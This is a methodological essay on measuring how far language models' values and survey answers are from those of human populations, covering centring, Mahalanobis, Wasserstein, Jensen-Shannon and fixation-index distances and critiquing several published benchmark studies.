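Borg and Bardi (2016), in *Should ratings of the importance of personal values be centered?*, quote Schwartz's two reasons for centring, which are that people use the rating scale differently and that trade-offs between values influence behaviour. GESIS, a German social science institute, also recommends centring for the 21-item questionnaire, for comparing priorities and for correlating values with other variables. Its instructions are to subtract the average of all 21 items rather than that of the ten value scores. The two averages differ slightly because universalism has three items and the other values have two.

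Borg and Bardi object to centring because a person's average rating may carry information. The scale labels low ratings as low importance, and most respondents should understand the labels. Someone who gives low ratings throughout may not be guided much by values, while someone who gives high ratings may be more "value-guided" in general. In five samples from Britain, the United States and Iran, the average rating correlated at 0.978 to 0.995 with the first principal component, the single dimension that captures the most variation in the ratings. That component accounted for between 27% and 46% of the variation. Centring therefore discards the largest source of differences between respondents, whether it reflects a habit of agreeing or real conviction.

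Centring also forces the scores to sum to zero, so a respondent cannot score higher on one value without scoring lower on others. If people rated ten values independently and with equal variance, centring alone would create a correlation of −1/9, or about −0.11, between every pair. Borg and Bardi cite a meta-analysis of 60 studies in which power correlated with agreeableness at −0.57 when researchers had centred the scores, and at −0.25 when they had not.

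The same constraint can mislead a reader who compares profiles value by value. For example, suppose a model gives the same scores as P, except that it rates power at 4.7 instead of 2.7. After centring, it is 1.6 points above P on power and 0.4 below P on each of the other four values. The model therefore appears to rate benevolence lower than the population does, although the two original ratings are the same.

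Schwartz's argument from trade-offs is convincing when the values on the list compete with each other, but weaker when a value competes with something else, such as money, effort or convenience. A person who rates every value at 2 and one who rates every value at 5 have identical centred profiles, but the first may be readier to give up any of these values for an easier life. Centred ratings also measure trade-offs only indirectly. As Bilsky, Gollan and colleagues note in *On the relative importance of personal values*, respondents rate each value independently, and the researcher works out the relative importance afterwards.

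A researcher can investigate what a language model's elevation means by, for example, adding portraits of people who do not care about wealth, safety or success. If the model's ratings of its resemblance to these people are also high, its high average is mostly a tendency to agree, and centring is appropriate. Without such evidence, reporting the elevation term separately is safer than dropping it, because readers who consider it noise can ignore it.

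### Values that rise and fall together

Euclidean distance treats every value as a separate dimension, so it can count the same difference twice. Suppose a questionnaire had two scales for power, one about wealth and one about status, and people who scored high on one nearly always scored high on the other. A model that cared more about power than people do would show a gap on both scales. Adding the second scale would roughly double the amount that power contributes to the squared distance, even though the model's values would be the same.

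Mahalanobis distance corrects for this by using the covariance matrix S, which records how much each value varies across respondents and how strongly each pair of values varies together:

D_M² = (x − y)ᵀ S⁻¹ (x − y).

With two values that each have a variance of 1 and correlate at ρ, and gaps of d₁ and d₂, this becomes

D_M² = (d₁² − 2ρd₁d₂ + d₂²) / (1 − ρ²).

If ρ = 0, D_M² is the ordinary squared distance. If ρ = 0.8 and the model is one point above the population on both values, D_M² is 1.1 instead of 2, so the two gaps count as little more than one. If the model is one point above on one value and one point below on the other, D_M² is 10, because people seldom score high on one and low on the other.

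People's ratings of different values mostly correlate positively, so Mahalanobis distance has an effect similar to mild centring. Suppose all five values in the running example have a variance of 1 and every pair correlates at 0.3. The formula then divides the elevation term by 2.2 and the rest of the squared distance by 0.7. The resulting squared distance is 4.8 for Model A and 1.1 for Model B. Model B is still closer, but the ratio between the squared distances falls from almost 12 to about 4.

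Correcting for the correlation between values is right when two scales measure the same thing, because that thing should not count twice. Power and achievement, however, may go together in people and still be different values, and a model that overrates both may well be further from the population than a model that overrates one. In that case, Mahalanobis distance measures how unusual a difference would be among people, not how much it matters.

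Estimating the matrix also takes a lot of data. Ten values require 55 variances and covariances, and 19 values require 190. With no more respondents than values, S has no inverse and the formula fails. Ten runs of a single model are therefore too few to estimate S for ten values, and researchers would normally have to take it from human data. The formula also fails when scores are centred on the average of the values, because each score can then be calculated from the others. Leaving out one value solves this.

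### What a single number hides

A distance does not show the direction of the differences. Model B is 0.6 below the population on benevolence and 0.5 above it on power. A model with every gap reversed, so that it was 0.6 above on benevolence and 0.5 below on power, would have the same squared distance of 0.80, but many people would find it much less worrying.

*Regression Analysis as an Alternative to Difference Scores* (Edwards, 1994) develops this objection for management research. Researchers in that field often reduce the gap between an employee and a job or employer to one number, then use it to predict an outcome such as job satisfaction. Citing Cronbach and Gleser, Edwards argues that similarity is meaningful only with respect to particular dimensions. A total over many dimensions can look reliable without having a clear meaning. For example, ten squared differences, each with a reliability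 of only 0.50 and correlated with one another at 0.10, add up to an index with a reliability of 0.74.

A difference score also mixes the effects of the two scores it is calculated from. *Ten Difference Score Myths* (Edwards, 2001) describes several studies which found that employees were more satisfied the more their experiences at work exceeded their expectations, and which concluded that met expectations matter. When later researchers analysed experiences and expectations separately, they found that satisfaction depended on experiences regardless of expectations.

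Edwards's alternative is polynomial regression. Let X be an employee's score on some dimension, Y the employer's score and Z the outcome. The researcher estimates

Z = b₀ + b₁X + b₂Y + b₃X² + b₄XY + b₅Y² + e,

where e is the error. A model that predicts Z from the squared difference (X − Y)² is a special case of this equation, because (X − Y)² = X² − 2XY + Y². It requires that b₁ = b₂ = 0, b₃ = b₅ and b₄ = −2b₃. In other words, it assumes that only the gap matters, that overshooting is as bad as undershooting, and that a match at a low level is as good as a match at a high one. With the full equation, researchers can test these assumptions. When Edwards relaxed such constraints in data on actual and desired features of jobs, the explained variance in job satisfaction nearly tripled on average. Extra terms always raise the explained variance somewhat, so a researcher has to test whether the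 rise exceeds chance and, ideally, whether it recurs in new data.

Tisak and Smith replied that a gap can be a concept in its own right. They saw the conflict between a supervisor's and a subordinate's ideas of a job as distinct from the ideas themselves. Edwards answered that the two ratings fully determine the gap, so it adds no information. This seems arithmetically right. It may still be true that the gap itself causes the harm, but that is a prediction about the regression coefficients, which the regression tests.

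The practical objections are stronger. *Further insight and additional inference methods for polynomial regression* lists complexity among the main arguments against the method. A full equation for ten values has 50 coefficients besides the constant. Edwards concedes that estimating them takes large samples and suggests merging conceptually similar dimensions. Yao and Ma, in *Toward a Holistic Perspective of Congruence Research With the Polynomial Regression Model*, reviewed 31 articles from leading management journals and concluded that the method had not brought the theoretical progress researchers had hoped for. But their review doesn't show that difference scores would have done better.

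Polynomial regression also needs an outcome to predict and many pairs of profiles. A researcher who only wants to describe how far one model is from one population has neither, so the method cannot replace a distance there. It would suit, for example, a study of whether people trust a model more when its values resemble their own, provided the study included several models. For description alone, the objection is a good reason to publish the signed gap for every value beside the total.

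### Four models and 49 nations

*Assessing the Alignment of Large Language Models With Human Values* (2024), one of the larger comparisons of this kind, compares models with humans on each value separately and calculates no overall distance. It tested Bard, Claude 2, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 in August 2023, so its results apply to models that developers have long since replaced. Each model completed the 57-item PVQ ten times, and the human data came from 53,472 people in 49 nations. The researchers centred the scores and compared each model's average on each of 19 values with the median of the 49 national groups.

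All four models scored higher than this median on universalism and lower on achievement, power and face (protecting one's public image). Three also scored higher on self-direction. GPT-3.5 did not, although the study's abstract lists self-direction as a priority for all the models. The models' scores for benevolence and conformity differed, and a statistical analysis could distinguish the four by their profiles. Because the scores were centred, the high scores for universalism partly account for the low scores for power and achievement. The low scores therefore don't show that the models rated these two values lower than people do in absolute terms.

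The study expresses each difference as a t value, which is the gap between a model and the human median divided by the standard error of the model's ten runs. A large t value can mean that the gap is large or only that the model's scores vary little from run to run. With ten runs, a gap of 0.1 points and a standard deviation of 0.1 give t = 3.2, above the study's threshold of 2.53, while a gap of 0.5 points and a standard deviation of 1 give only t = 1.6. We therefore can't determine from the t values which of the four models was closest to the human median.

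The researchers asked each model how well the portraits matched "the personality style the creators wanted you to have", so the answers may reflect what a model outputs about its developers' intentions rather than the priorities it shows in other tasks. As a check, the researchers posed two dilemmas from mental health care, ten times each, to every model. The models chose universalism over power and self-direction over tradition in all 80 answers. These choices fit the models' profiles, but because every model answered the same way, the dilemmas cannot show that differences between the profiles predict different choices.

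A later study supports part of the pattern. Shen and colleagues tested five newer models, including o3-mini and a version of DeepSeek-R1, and found that people often wanted AI assistants to uphold national security, while the models largely rejected it. In the 2024 study, three of the four models had also scored low on security. The later study is not a replication, though, because its questions were about the values an assistant should uphold, while those in the 2024 study were about the personality a model's developers intended.

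Shen and colleagues rescaled the ratings to run from 0 to 1 and used the Manhattan distance, averaged over contexts, to find the values on which people and models differed most. They also reduced each rating to agreement or disagreement and calculated an F1 score, on which the best model scored 0.529. Because they coded disagreement as 1, the usual F1 formula measures only the overlap between the values that people reject and those that the model rejects. A score near 0.5 is therefore possible even when people and a model agree on most values. If each rejected 10 of the 56 values and had 5 of these in common, the F1 score would be 0.5, although they would agree on 46 values, or 82%.

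## Comparing distributions of answers

Averages can hide how a population disagrees. Suppose half the people in a survey choose option 1 on a four-option question and the other half choose option 4. A model that splits its answers evenly between options 2 and 3 has the same average, 2.5, so the distance between the averages is zero even though the model never gives an answer that anyone in the survey chose.

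The same thing happens with real countries. Brazil and Turkey score 38 and 37 on Hofstede's individualism dimension and have similar scores on most of the others. But Muthukrishna, Bell and colleagues (2020) point out in *Beyond western, educated, industrial, rich, and democratic (WEIRD) psychology* that Brazilians differ among themselves in their beliefs and values much more than Turks do. To detect such differences, researchers compare whole answer distributions.

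### Four measures of difference

Let pᵢ be the share of people who choose option i, and qᵢ the share of the model's answers that fall on it. Total variation is half the sum of the gaps:

TV(P, Q) = ½ Σᵢ |pᵢ − qᵢ|.

Total variation distance is the share of answers that would have to move to another option to make the two distributions equal. It runs from 0 to 1.

Kullback-Leibler divergence comes from information theory:

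KL(P‖Q) = Σᵢ pᵢ log₂(pᵢ/qᵢ).

KL divergence, written KL(P‖Q), measures in bits how much worse we predict people's answers if we use the model's distribution, Q, instead of the true one, P. It is not symmetric. If people split 60/40 on a question and a model splits 90/10, KL(P‖Q) is 0.45 bits and KL(Q‖P) is 0.33 bits.

Jensen-Shannon divergence removes the asymmetry by comparing both distributions with their average, M = (P + Q)/2:

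JS(P, Q) = ½ KL(P‖M) + ½ KL(Q‖M).

The Jensen-Shannon divergence is 0 for identical distributions and 1 bit for distributions that share no option. Its square root, the Jensen-Shannon distance, satisfies the triangle inequality.

These three measures treat the options as unordered labels. Wasserstein distance uses their order. If F(k) is the share of answers at option k or below, and there are n options one step apart, then

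W(P, Q) = Σ |F_P(k) − F_Q(k)|, summed over k from 1 to n − 1.

We can picture each distribution as piles of answers along the response scale. W is the smallest average number of steps the answers must move to turn one set of piles into the other. In the opening example, half the answers move from option 1 to option 2 and the other half from 4 to 3. Each moves one step, so W = 1.

| People | Model | Gap in averages | TV | JS | W |
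|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Half 1, half 4 | Half 2, half 3 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| All 2 | Always 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| All 2 | Always 4 | 2 | 1 | 1 | 2 |

If everyone chooses option 2, a model that always chooses 1 and a model that always chooses 4 are equally far from the people by total variation and by Jensen-Shannon divergence, because neither ever gives the same answer as the people. By Wasserstein distance (W), the second model is twice as far away as the first. W is never smaller than the gap between the averages, and the two are equal when turning one distribution into the other only requires moving answers in one direction (as shown in the table). Comparing averages can therefore understate the difference measured by W, but can't overstate it.

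Wasserstein distance, like averaging, treats the steps between options as equal. It also needs the options to have an order. On a question about whether a country should prioritize maintaining order, fighting rising prices or protecting free speech, no option lies between the others. If we count a move between any two options as 1, W becomes total variation, so it seems sensible to use W for ordered options and total variation or Jensen-Shannon divergence for the rest. The choice matters in practice because a study by Jindřich Libovický, discussed in the next section, found only weak agreement between metrics.

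### The first benchmarks and their scores

Researchers in AI took up this kind of comparison in 2023. Shibani Santurkar and colleagues built OpinionQA, a set of 1,498 questions on 15 topics from surveys by the Pew Research Center, an American polling organisation. They compared nine language models with demographic groups in the United States. Czolgowski and Iyasele (2026), in *Cultural Misalignment in Large Language Models*, describe its alignment score as the standard metric in the field. For a question with N options, the score is

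1 − W/(N − 1),

averaged over all questions. The divisor is the largest distance the scale allows, so the score runs from 0 to 1. The divided population and the middling model from the opening example score 1 − 1/3, or 0.67.

That score looks respectable for a model that shares no answer with the population, because low scores are hard to get. If people's answers are spread evenly over four options, a model does worst by choosing the same end of the scale every time. Its answers are then 1.5 steps from people's on average, which still scores 0.5. A model can score 0 only when people all choose the same end of the scale. Scores therefore cover a narrower range on questions where people disagree than on questions where they agree, and an average over both is difficult to interpret without a baseline.

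Esin Durmus and colleagues at Anthropic released GlobalOpinionQA in the same year, extending the comparison to many countries with questions from the World Values Survey and Pew's international surveys. Its similarity score is one minus the Jensen-Shannon distance, which ignores the order of the options. If everyone in a country chooses option 2 of four and a model always chooses option 1, the similarity is 0 by this score and 0.67 by the OpinionQA score. Comparing one model's GlobalOpinionQA score with another's OpinionQA score therefore doesn't show which model is closer to people.

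Recent studies apply the same tools to finer groups. Czolgowski and Iyasele compared three open models, one each from the United States, Poland and China, with 63 groups of people defined by country, sex, age and education. No model fit its home country best, contrary to what they expected. Of all the pairs of model and country, the Chinese model, Qwen3-4B, and the Chinese population were furthest apart. Their normalised Wasserstein distance was 0.436, or about 1.3 steps per answer on a four-option scale. Qwen3-4B was also the smallest of the three models, so with one model per country the study can't separate the effect of origin from that of size.

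The researchers then trained each model further on the five groups it fitted worst. For the Polish model, Bielik, this cut misalignment by 16.8% and improved the fit for all five groups. However, the groups it fitted worst changed from older Americans to older Chinese people. An average distance would have shown the improvement but not this change.

### Zero cells and small samples

Kullback-Leibler divergence is infinite when the model never gives an answer that some people give, because qᵢ is zero and pᵢ/qᵢ is infinite. This happens often, because models tend to concentrate on a few options and researchers draw a limited number of answers. Researchers usually avoid the problem by adding a small count to every option, but the result then depends mostly on the count they add. Suppose people split 60/40 and a model gives the majority answer in all 50 runs. Adding 1 to each option's count gives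 a divergence of 1.3 bits, while adding 0.01 gives 3.9 bits. Reversing the direction also avoids the zero in this case, since KL(Q‖P) is 0.74 bits, but it measures how well the human distribution predicts the model's answers instead of the reverse. Jensen-Shannon divergence is always finite, because the average M contains every option that either side uses.

Small samples distort all these measures in a less visible way. Two samples from the same distribution rarely match exactly, and a distance can't be negative, so chance makes identical distributions look different. Suppose people's answers are spread evenly over four options, and a model's true distribution is the same. With 50 draws from the model, the expected Wasserstein distance is about 0.15 steps, and the OpinionQA score is 0.95 instead of 1. With 10 draws, the distance is about 0.35 and the score 0.88. Averaging over hundreds of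 questions doesn't remove this bias, although it makes the average more precise.

The bias is largest when the true distance is small, because errors in the two directions largely cancel when the distributions are far apart. It also differs between models. When the researcher draws few answers, a model that varies as people do will look further from people than it is, while a model that gives the same answer every time has no sampling error. Finer demographic categories leave fewer respondents in each, so small minorities will also tend to look further from any model than large groups do.

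A researcher can estimate this bias by pooling the human and model answers, splitting them at random into two groups of the original sizes, and computing the distance between the groups. The average distance over many random splits is roughly what chance alone would produce. Where the developer provides the model's probabilities, using them directly removes the model's share of the error. Most studies resample the data to get a confidence interval, which shows the uncertainty but does not correct the bias.

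### The cultural fixation index

Muthukrishna and colleagues adapted their measure from population genetics, where the fixation index F_ST describes how far two populations have separated. Their version treats survey questions like positions in the genome and answers like gene variants. Let H be the probability that two randomly chosen people give different answers. We calculate it for both groups pooled together (H_T) and within each group, and average the two within-group values (H_S). The index is

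F_ST = (H_T − H_S)/H_T.

The distance between two groups on a question is 0 if their answers have the same distribution, and 1 if each group is unanimous but the two disagree. The distance between two countries is the average over questions.

The distances come from the answers of 170,247 people in 80 countries. Canada is 0.026 from the United States, Great Britain 0.046, China 0.150 and Egypt 0.234. All distances from the United States and from China are below 0.3, so most disagreement lies within countries rather than between them. Distances from one country don't determine how far apart the others are. Sweden and Colombia are about equally far from the United States (0.115 and 0.102) and from China (0.186 and 0.182), but they are 0.261 from each other.

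Because people in some countries choose extreme options more readily, Muthukrishna and colleagues merged answers that point the same way, such as "very important" and "rather important". This is sensible, but it discards real differences in strength, so two populations that both lean liberal, one mildly and one strongly, can have a distance of zero. The country distances are otherwise fairly robust. When the researchers dropped a random half of the questions, the results still correlated with the originals at 0.95 for distances from the United States and 0.87 for distances from China. *Machine Learning Culture* measured distance by how accurately a trained classifier could tell two countries' respondents apart, and its results correlated with the fixation index at 0.76 for distances from the United States and 0.63 for distances from China.

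The index has a serious drawback for comparisons with a language model. It can place a population closer to one whose majority holds the opposite view than to a model that always gives the first population's majority answer. Suppose 60% of people answer yes to a question and 40% answer no, and a model always answers yes. Two randomly chosen people disagree with probability 2 × 0.6 × 0.4 = 0.48, and two of the model's answers never disagree, so H_S, the average of the two, is 0.24. In the pooled group, 80% of the answers are yes, so H_T is 0.32 and the index is (0.32 − 0.24)/0.32 = 0.25. If the model is replaced by a second population in which only 20% answer yes, H_S rises to 0.40 and H_T to 0.48, but the index falls to 0.17.

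Total variation is 0.4 in both cases. The fixation index differs because it divides the squared gap by the variety in the pooled answers, which is lower when one side is unanimous. Jensen-Shannon divergence has the same tendency, at 0.24 bits for the model and 0.12 for the second population. Treating a unanimous side as further away is reasonable in genetics, where a lack of variation is itself evidence of separation. But for judging whether a model shares people's values, both measures seem to rank the two cases in the wrong order.

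For categorical answers, Muthukrishna and colleagues print a slightly different formula, which adds the groups' squared deviations from the pooled share and divides by the number of groups minus one. With two groups, this doubles the results, to 0.50 and 0.33. It would also give 2 for two groups in complete opposition, although the article states a maximum of 1. The two cases keep the same order, so the drawback remains. But anyone comparing a new figure with the published country distances should use the original code, since a factor of two is larger than many of the differences between countries.

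AnthroTools' *cultFST*, a function for the statistics language R, uses another version that weights each group by its sample size. With equal samples, it gives the same 0.25 and 0.17 as the simple formula. But with 1,000 people and 100 answers from the model, the model's distance falls from 0.25 to 0.06 because the pooled group is mostly people. A researcher could therefore make a model look closer to people by collecting fewer answers from it.

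Sampling error also affects this index. By the simple formula, two samples of n people from the same population will differ by about 1/(2n) on average, which is 0.005 for n = 100. Muthukrishna and colleagues found a mean distance of only 0.01 between regions of the United States, compared with 0.11 for India, and they included regions with as few as 100 respondents. Some of the American figure may therefore be noise. The index also violates the triangle inequality. A population in which 50% answer yes is 0.33 from one in which nobody does and 0.33 from one in which everybody does, but those two populations are 1 apart.

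Atari, Xue and colleagues (2023), in *Which Humans?*, used the published distances to study OpenAI's GPT. They asked the model questions from the World Values Survey, drew 1,000 answers to each, and compared them with the answers of 94,278 people in 65 nations. The model was closest to the United States and Uruguay and furthest from countries such as Ethiopia, Pakistan and Kyrgyzstan. In the main analysis, they measured the model's similarity to each nation by correlating its answers with the nation's average answers. This similarity fell as the nation's cultural distance from the United States rose, with a correlation of −0.70 across the 49 nations that had both figures.

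Atari and colleagues did not calculate a fixation index for GPT, although their study is sometimes taken as a measurement of the model's own cultural distance. They used the index only to measure how far the human populations are from one another, and they compared GPT's answers with those populations' averages. A model whose answers never varied could therefore produce the same result. The study does show that GPT's answers resembled those of Americans and culturally similar populations more than those of others. The similarity correlated even more strongly, at 0.85, both with the United Nations' Human Development Index and with the logarithm of GDP per person, so a nation's wealth and development describe the pattern at least as well as its cultural distance from the United States does.

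### 106 models and 95,000 people

The largest recent comparison of this kind is *Do LLMs Have Values?* by Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2026). They gave 106 models 242 items from the seventh wave of the World Values Survey. Each item appeared in 625 contexts, one for every combination of five levels of economic pressure, social norms, risk to the community and position in a hierarchy. The researchers converted the models' answers and those of about 95,000 people into scores on Schwartz's ten values, then compared the distributions of these scores.

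Wasserstein distance is laborious to compute in ten dimensions, so they treated each cloud as a Gaussian, the multidimensional form of the bell curve. A Gaussian is fully described by its mean μ and its covariance matrix Σ, and the squared distance has an exact formula:

W₂² = ‖μ_P − μ_Q‖² + Tr(Σ_P + Σ_Q − 2(Σ_P^½ Σ_Q Σ_P^½)^½),

where Tr adds up the diagonal entries of a matrix. The subscript 2 indicates that this version squares each movement before averaging. With a single value, the formula reduces to (μ_P − μ_Q)² + (σ_P − σ_Q)², where σ is the standard deviation. The first term measures how far the centre has shifted and the second how much the spread differs.

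The largest distance between any two national groups was 0.484. Most models were further than that from even the most similar nation. The difference in means accounted for about 92% of the squared gap. Zhang and colleagues conclude that models have their own narrow set of values, outside the range of human populations. Eleven of 21 representative models also varied less than the least varied nation.

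The method has some weaknesses that bear on this conclusion, including how the researchers mapped survey items to values. They asked five language models (GPT-4o, GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and DeepSeek-R1) which of Schwartz's values each item expresses, and took a majority vote. For the question of how important friends are in the respondent's life, all five chose stimulation and conformity, though friendship seems to fit Schwartz's definition of benevolence better. An interpretation shared by all five models may still be wrong, and all five belong to families that the study then evaluated.

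The number of items measuring each value probably differs a good deal as well. The study's tables show how far prompting and training moved two small models on each value, and the shifts in power are all close to 0, 0.17, 0.33, 0.5 or 0.83. Two four-option questions would produce these shifts, so power may be measured by very few items, even though it has the same weight in the distance as any other value.

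The lack of centring probably matters more. The researchers coded answers from 0 to 1 and averaged them, but report no correction for a respondent's general level. One step on a four-option question is 0.33. If a model answered half a step more favourably than people on every item, all ten scores would rise by about 0.17, and the distance would be √10 × 0.17, or about 0.53. That exceeds the largest distance between nations, even though the model and people would have the same priorities. Zhang and colleagues describe the models' values as idealised and positive, and a general tendency to endorse things would give the same impression. Reporting the elevation term separately would show how much of the 92% it accounts for.

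The comparison of spreads is also uneven, because each person contributes one point to the human cloud, while each model contributes one point per context, calculated from its probabilities over the answer options. A model that was evenly split between the lowest and highest options on every question, in every context, would have a spread of zero because all its points would coincide. The human cloud reflects disagreement between people, but a model's cloud reflects only its sensitivity to context, so it is unsurprising that many models vary less than nations do.

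The main result is about averages, even though the method compares distributions. If 92% of the squared distance comes from the mean, then leaving out the spread would reduce the distance by only about 4%. The Gaussian form also misses some differences that distributional measures are meant to detect. Suppose that on a five-option question, half of one population chooses 2 and half chooses 4, while in another population three quarters choose 3, one eighth choose 1 and one eighth choose 5. Both have a mean of 3 and a standard deviation of 1, so their Gaussian distance is zero, but their ordinary Wasserstein distance is one full step on the answer scale.

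### Whether a model should have a population's spread

Total variation, the two divergences and the ordinary Wasserstein distance are zero only if the model gives each answer exactly as often as people do. Matching these frequencies is the right target for a model that simulates a survey. Market researchers who ask a model for 1,000 synthetic respondents want to know how many will object to a product, as well as what the average respondent thinks.

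Matching the human distribution is less clearly the right target for an assistant. If 60% of people think it wrong to lie to a dying relative and 40% do not, a model that matches this distribution will give some users one answer and others the opposite, even though nothing about the users explains the difference. We would say that a person who answered this way had no settled view. Zhang and colleagues argue that models should be evaluated as a population because they absorb the statistical patterns of large collections of text, but the source of a model's answers doesn't determine how they ought to vary.

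A person with settled views would also fail a distributional test against their own country. In the Gaussian formula, someone who always gives the same answers has no spread, so the second term equals the country's whole variance. For a randomly chosen person, the first term has the same expected size. On average, half of the squared distance between people and their own country would therefore come from the mean and half from the missing spread. Zhang and colleagues found that the mean's share for models was 92%, which is some evidence that the models are further from a country's mean than a typical individual is. The comparison is rough because the models' answers vary across contexts, which reduces the second term.

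Another measure is how often the model disagrees with a randomly chosen person. In the 60/40 population, a model that always gives the majority answer disagrees with 40% of people. A model that reproduces the split disagrees 48% of the time, because its answer and the person's vary independently. The second model is at distance zero from the population by every distributional measure, but it disagrees with individuals more often. Distributional distance and individual disagreement are different quantities, so refining the metric can't settle which one matters.

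Spread in an assistant's answers still matters. A person who always gives the majority view influences a few acquaintances, but a widely used model that does so gives that view to millions, including people in the minority. A model would help those people by changing its answers appropriately when it has relevant information about the user or the community it serves. Answering at random would not help them much, since the answers would not be matched to the person.

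In *Aligned but Flattened*, Zhang, Xu and Zhang (2026) tested whether training models on cultural data produces this kind of sensitivity. They trained six open models, with 4 to 9 billion parameters each, on World Values Survey answers from 14 countries. They then asked each model to answer 31 questions as people with particular demographic profiles, including country, age, sex, education and social class. The alignment score compares the model's answer with that of the real person who has the profile. On questions with ordered answers, it is 1 minus the gap between the two answers, where the gap is measured as a fraction of the largest possible gap. On other questions, it is 1 for a match and 0 otherwise. The diversity score is the average disagreement, by the same measure, between a model's answers for people from different countries.

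Training raised alignment in all six models, by 1.7 to 11.9 points out of 100. Diversity fell from at least 17.5 to below 11 in every model, compared with 37.9 for real people. The trained models used an average of 1.1 to 1.7 different options per question, while people used 3.6. On the question of how often the respondent attends religious services, the trained models' answers clustered heavily on the most common human answer, which 39% of people gave.

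The alignment score favours this kind of collapse. Where the profile doesn't predict a person's answer, a model scores best by always giving the most common answer to an unordered question and the median answer to an ordered one. In the 60/40 population, a model that always gives the majority answer scores 60, and one that reproduces the split scores 52. The human diversity of 37.9 means that two people from different countries have an average agreement of 62.1. Two of the trained models, Mistral and Llama-3, scored not far above that, at 69.9 and 68.0, after training on data without the United States and Australia.

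The researchers also set the temperature to zero, so each model always gave its most probable answer. If a model had learned the population's answers perfectly and assigned 60% to one answer and 40% to the other for every profile, it would still give the first answer every time, and its diversity would be 0. The low scores therefore show only that the most probable answer depends less on the profile after training than before. The models may still have kept the human distribution, because the study did not measure their distributions.

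Some of that may be correct. Czolgowski and Iyasele cite a study in which demographic attributes explained less than 10% of the variation in people's answers on most subjective tasks. The profiles in *Aligned but Flattened* also include country, which is more informative, but the fixation indices suggest that even country accounts for a minor share of disagreement. A model that changed its answer with every change of profile could be relying on stereotypes.

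When asked how much the respondent trusts people of another nationality, nearly all the trained models answered "do not trust very much" for every profile. Only 27% of people had given this answer, while 54% had said "trust somewhat". *Aligned but Flattened* interprets the models' choice as a cautious middle option close to most human answers. But always answering "trust somewhat" would have scored about 79 on the study's own measure, against 74 for the models' answer, so the score doesn't explain the collapse. Temperature zero doesn't explain it either, because models that had learned the human distribution would have picked the most common answer. Something in the training seems to have gone wrong.

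The evidence that minorities lose out is mixed. After training on all 14 countries, Qwen2.5's alignment with the group of Nigerians that the models fitted worst dropped from 51.5 to 37.6. But the same training raised alignment with this group in three of the six models and barely changed it in a fourth. Alignment fell in all six only when the researchers left out the American and Australian data. To find out whether training erases minority views or only leaves them less probable than another answer, researchers would need to compare each model's full probabilities for each profile with the answers of many people who share that profile.

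## Comparing the relations among values

Two populations can have the same distribution of answers to every question and still differ in how individuals combine those answers. Suppose that in population U, half the people rate benevolence at 5 and power at 3, and the other half do the reverse. In population V, half the people rate both values at 5 and the other half rate both at 3. Each value has the same distribution of ratings in U and V, so comparing the values one at a time shows no difference. But the correlation between the two values is −1 in U and 1 in V.

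Schwartz's circle describes correlations of this kind. To test whether a model's answers have the same value structure as people's, researchers need to measure the distance between two whole patterns of correlation.

### The distance between two correlation matrices

A correlation matrix lists the correlation between every pair of values, or of survey questions, across respondents. If R and S are two such matrices, their Frobenius distance is

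‖R − S‖ = √Σᵢⱼ (rᵢⱼ − sᵢⱼ)².

This is the Euclidean distance applied to the entries of the matrices. Each pair of values appears twice, once above the diagonal and once below. Here are invented correlations for a group of people and two models.

| | Benevolence and power | Benevolence and achievement | Power and achievement | Distance from people |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | −0.5 | −0.3 | 0.5 | 0 |
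| Model C | −0.9 | −0.8 | 0.9 | 1.07 |
| Model D | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1.09 |

Model C has almost the same pattern as people, but its correlations are too strong. Model D has no structure at all. They are almost equally far from people because the distance mixes the strength of the correlations with their pattern. We can separate the two in much the same way as the scatter and shape of a profile:

‖R − S‖² = (‖R‖ − ‖S‖)² + 2‖R‖‖S‖(1 − c).

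Here ‖R‖ is the norm, the square root of the sum of R's squared entries, and c is the cosine similarity between the entries of the two matrices. These calculations omit the diagonal because every value correlates perfectly with itself. The first term is the difference in strength, which accounts for 95% of Model C's squared distance. A researcher interested only in the pattern can instead correlate the entries of the two matrices. This correlation is 0.99 for Model C and undefined for Model D.

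### Close averages and distant correlations

*On the Credibility of Evaluating LLMs using Survey Questions* (Libovický, 2026) applied the Frobenius distance to 143 questions from the World Values Survey. It tested four small open models (Llama 3, Mistral, EuroLLM and Qwen 2.5) in English, German and Czech. The models either gave only a number or justified each answer first. The study also compared sampling with greedy decoding, which always picks the most probable token. Each model answered the whole questionnaire in a single conversation, and each conversation counted as one respondent. Greedy decoding produces no variation between conversations, so only the sampled answers have correlations to compare.

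The human data came from the United States, Britain, Czechia, Germany, Iran and China. Besides the correlation distance, Libovický calculated the Kullback-Leibler divergence and the mean squared difference between average answers, with every answer rescaled to run from 0 to 1. These are the results for sampled answers in English, compared with Americans:

| | Mean squared difference | Correlation distance |
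|---|---|---|
| Llama 3, number only | 0.073 | 1.26 |
| Llama 3, with justification | 0.059 | 1.29 |
| Mistral, number only | 0.041 | 1.17 |
| Mistral, with justification | 0.022 | 1.62 |
| EuroLLM, number only | 0.059 | 1.56 |
| EuroLLM, with justification | 0.125 | 1.74 |
| Qwen, number only | 0.074 | 2.13 |
| Qwen, with justification | 0.062 | 1.25 |

When it justified its answers, Mistral came closest to Americans on average. Its mean squared difference from them was 0.022, about the same as that between Germany and Czechia (0.024). But its correlation distance was 1.62, while those between the six human populations range from 0.64 (Germany and China) to 0.95 (the United States and Iran). Justifying the answers brought Mistral's averages closer to people's but moved its correlations further away. For Qwen, it brought both closer.

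Across the study's set-ups, the mean squared difference and the Kullback-Leibler divergence had a Pearson correlation of 0.47 and a rank correlation of 0.72. The correlation distance had Pearson correlations of −0.39 with the mean squared difference and −0.08 with the divergence. Libovický infers that agreement on averages and agreement on structure are different and sometimes opposed. The claim that they differ is well supported, but whether they are opposed depends on the model. The correlation between the mean squared difference and the correlation distance was −0.66 for Mistral and −0.37 for Llama 3, but 0.28 for EuroLLM and 0.12 for Qwen.

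Much of Mistral's distance probably comes from the strength of its correlations. Its correlation matrix had a norm of 2.80, compared with 1.66 for Americans. By the formula above, strength accounts for about half of the squared distance. This estimate is rough because the published figures are not fully consistent. For example, Qwen's norm exceeds Germany's by 2.22, but the distance between them is given as 2.15, which is impossible if both were calculated from the same entries. Llama 3's norm of 1.70 was close to the American one, so nearly all of its distance must come from the pattern. Llama 3's smaller total distance therefore doesn't show that its pattern is closer to the American one than Mistral's is.

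Libovický concludes that correlations among values are more rigid in all the models than in people, but the detailed results include exceptions. When Llama 3 answered in English with only numbers, its norm was just 0.90, and its distance from China was 0.93, which is within the human range.

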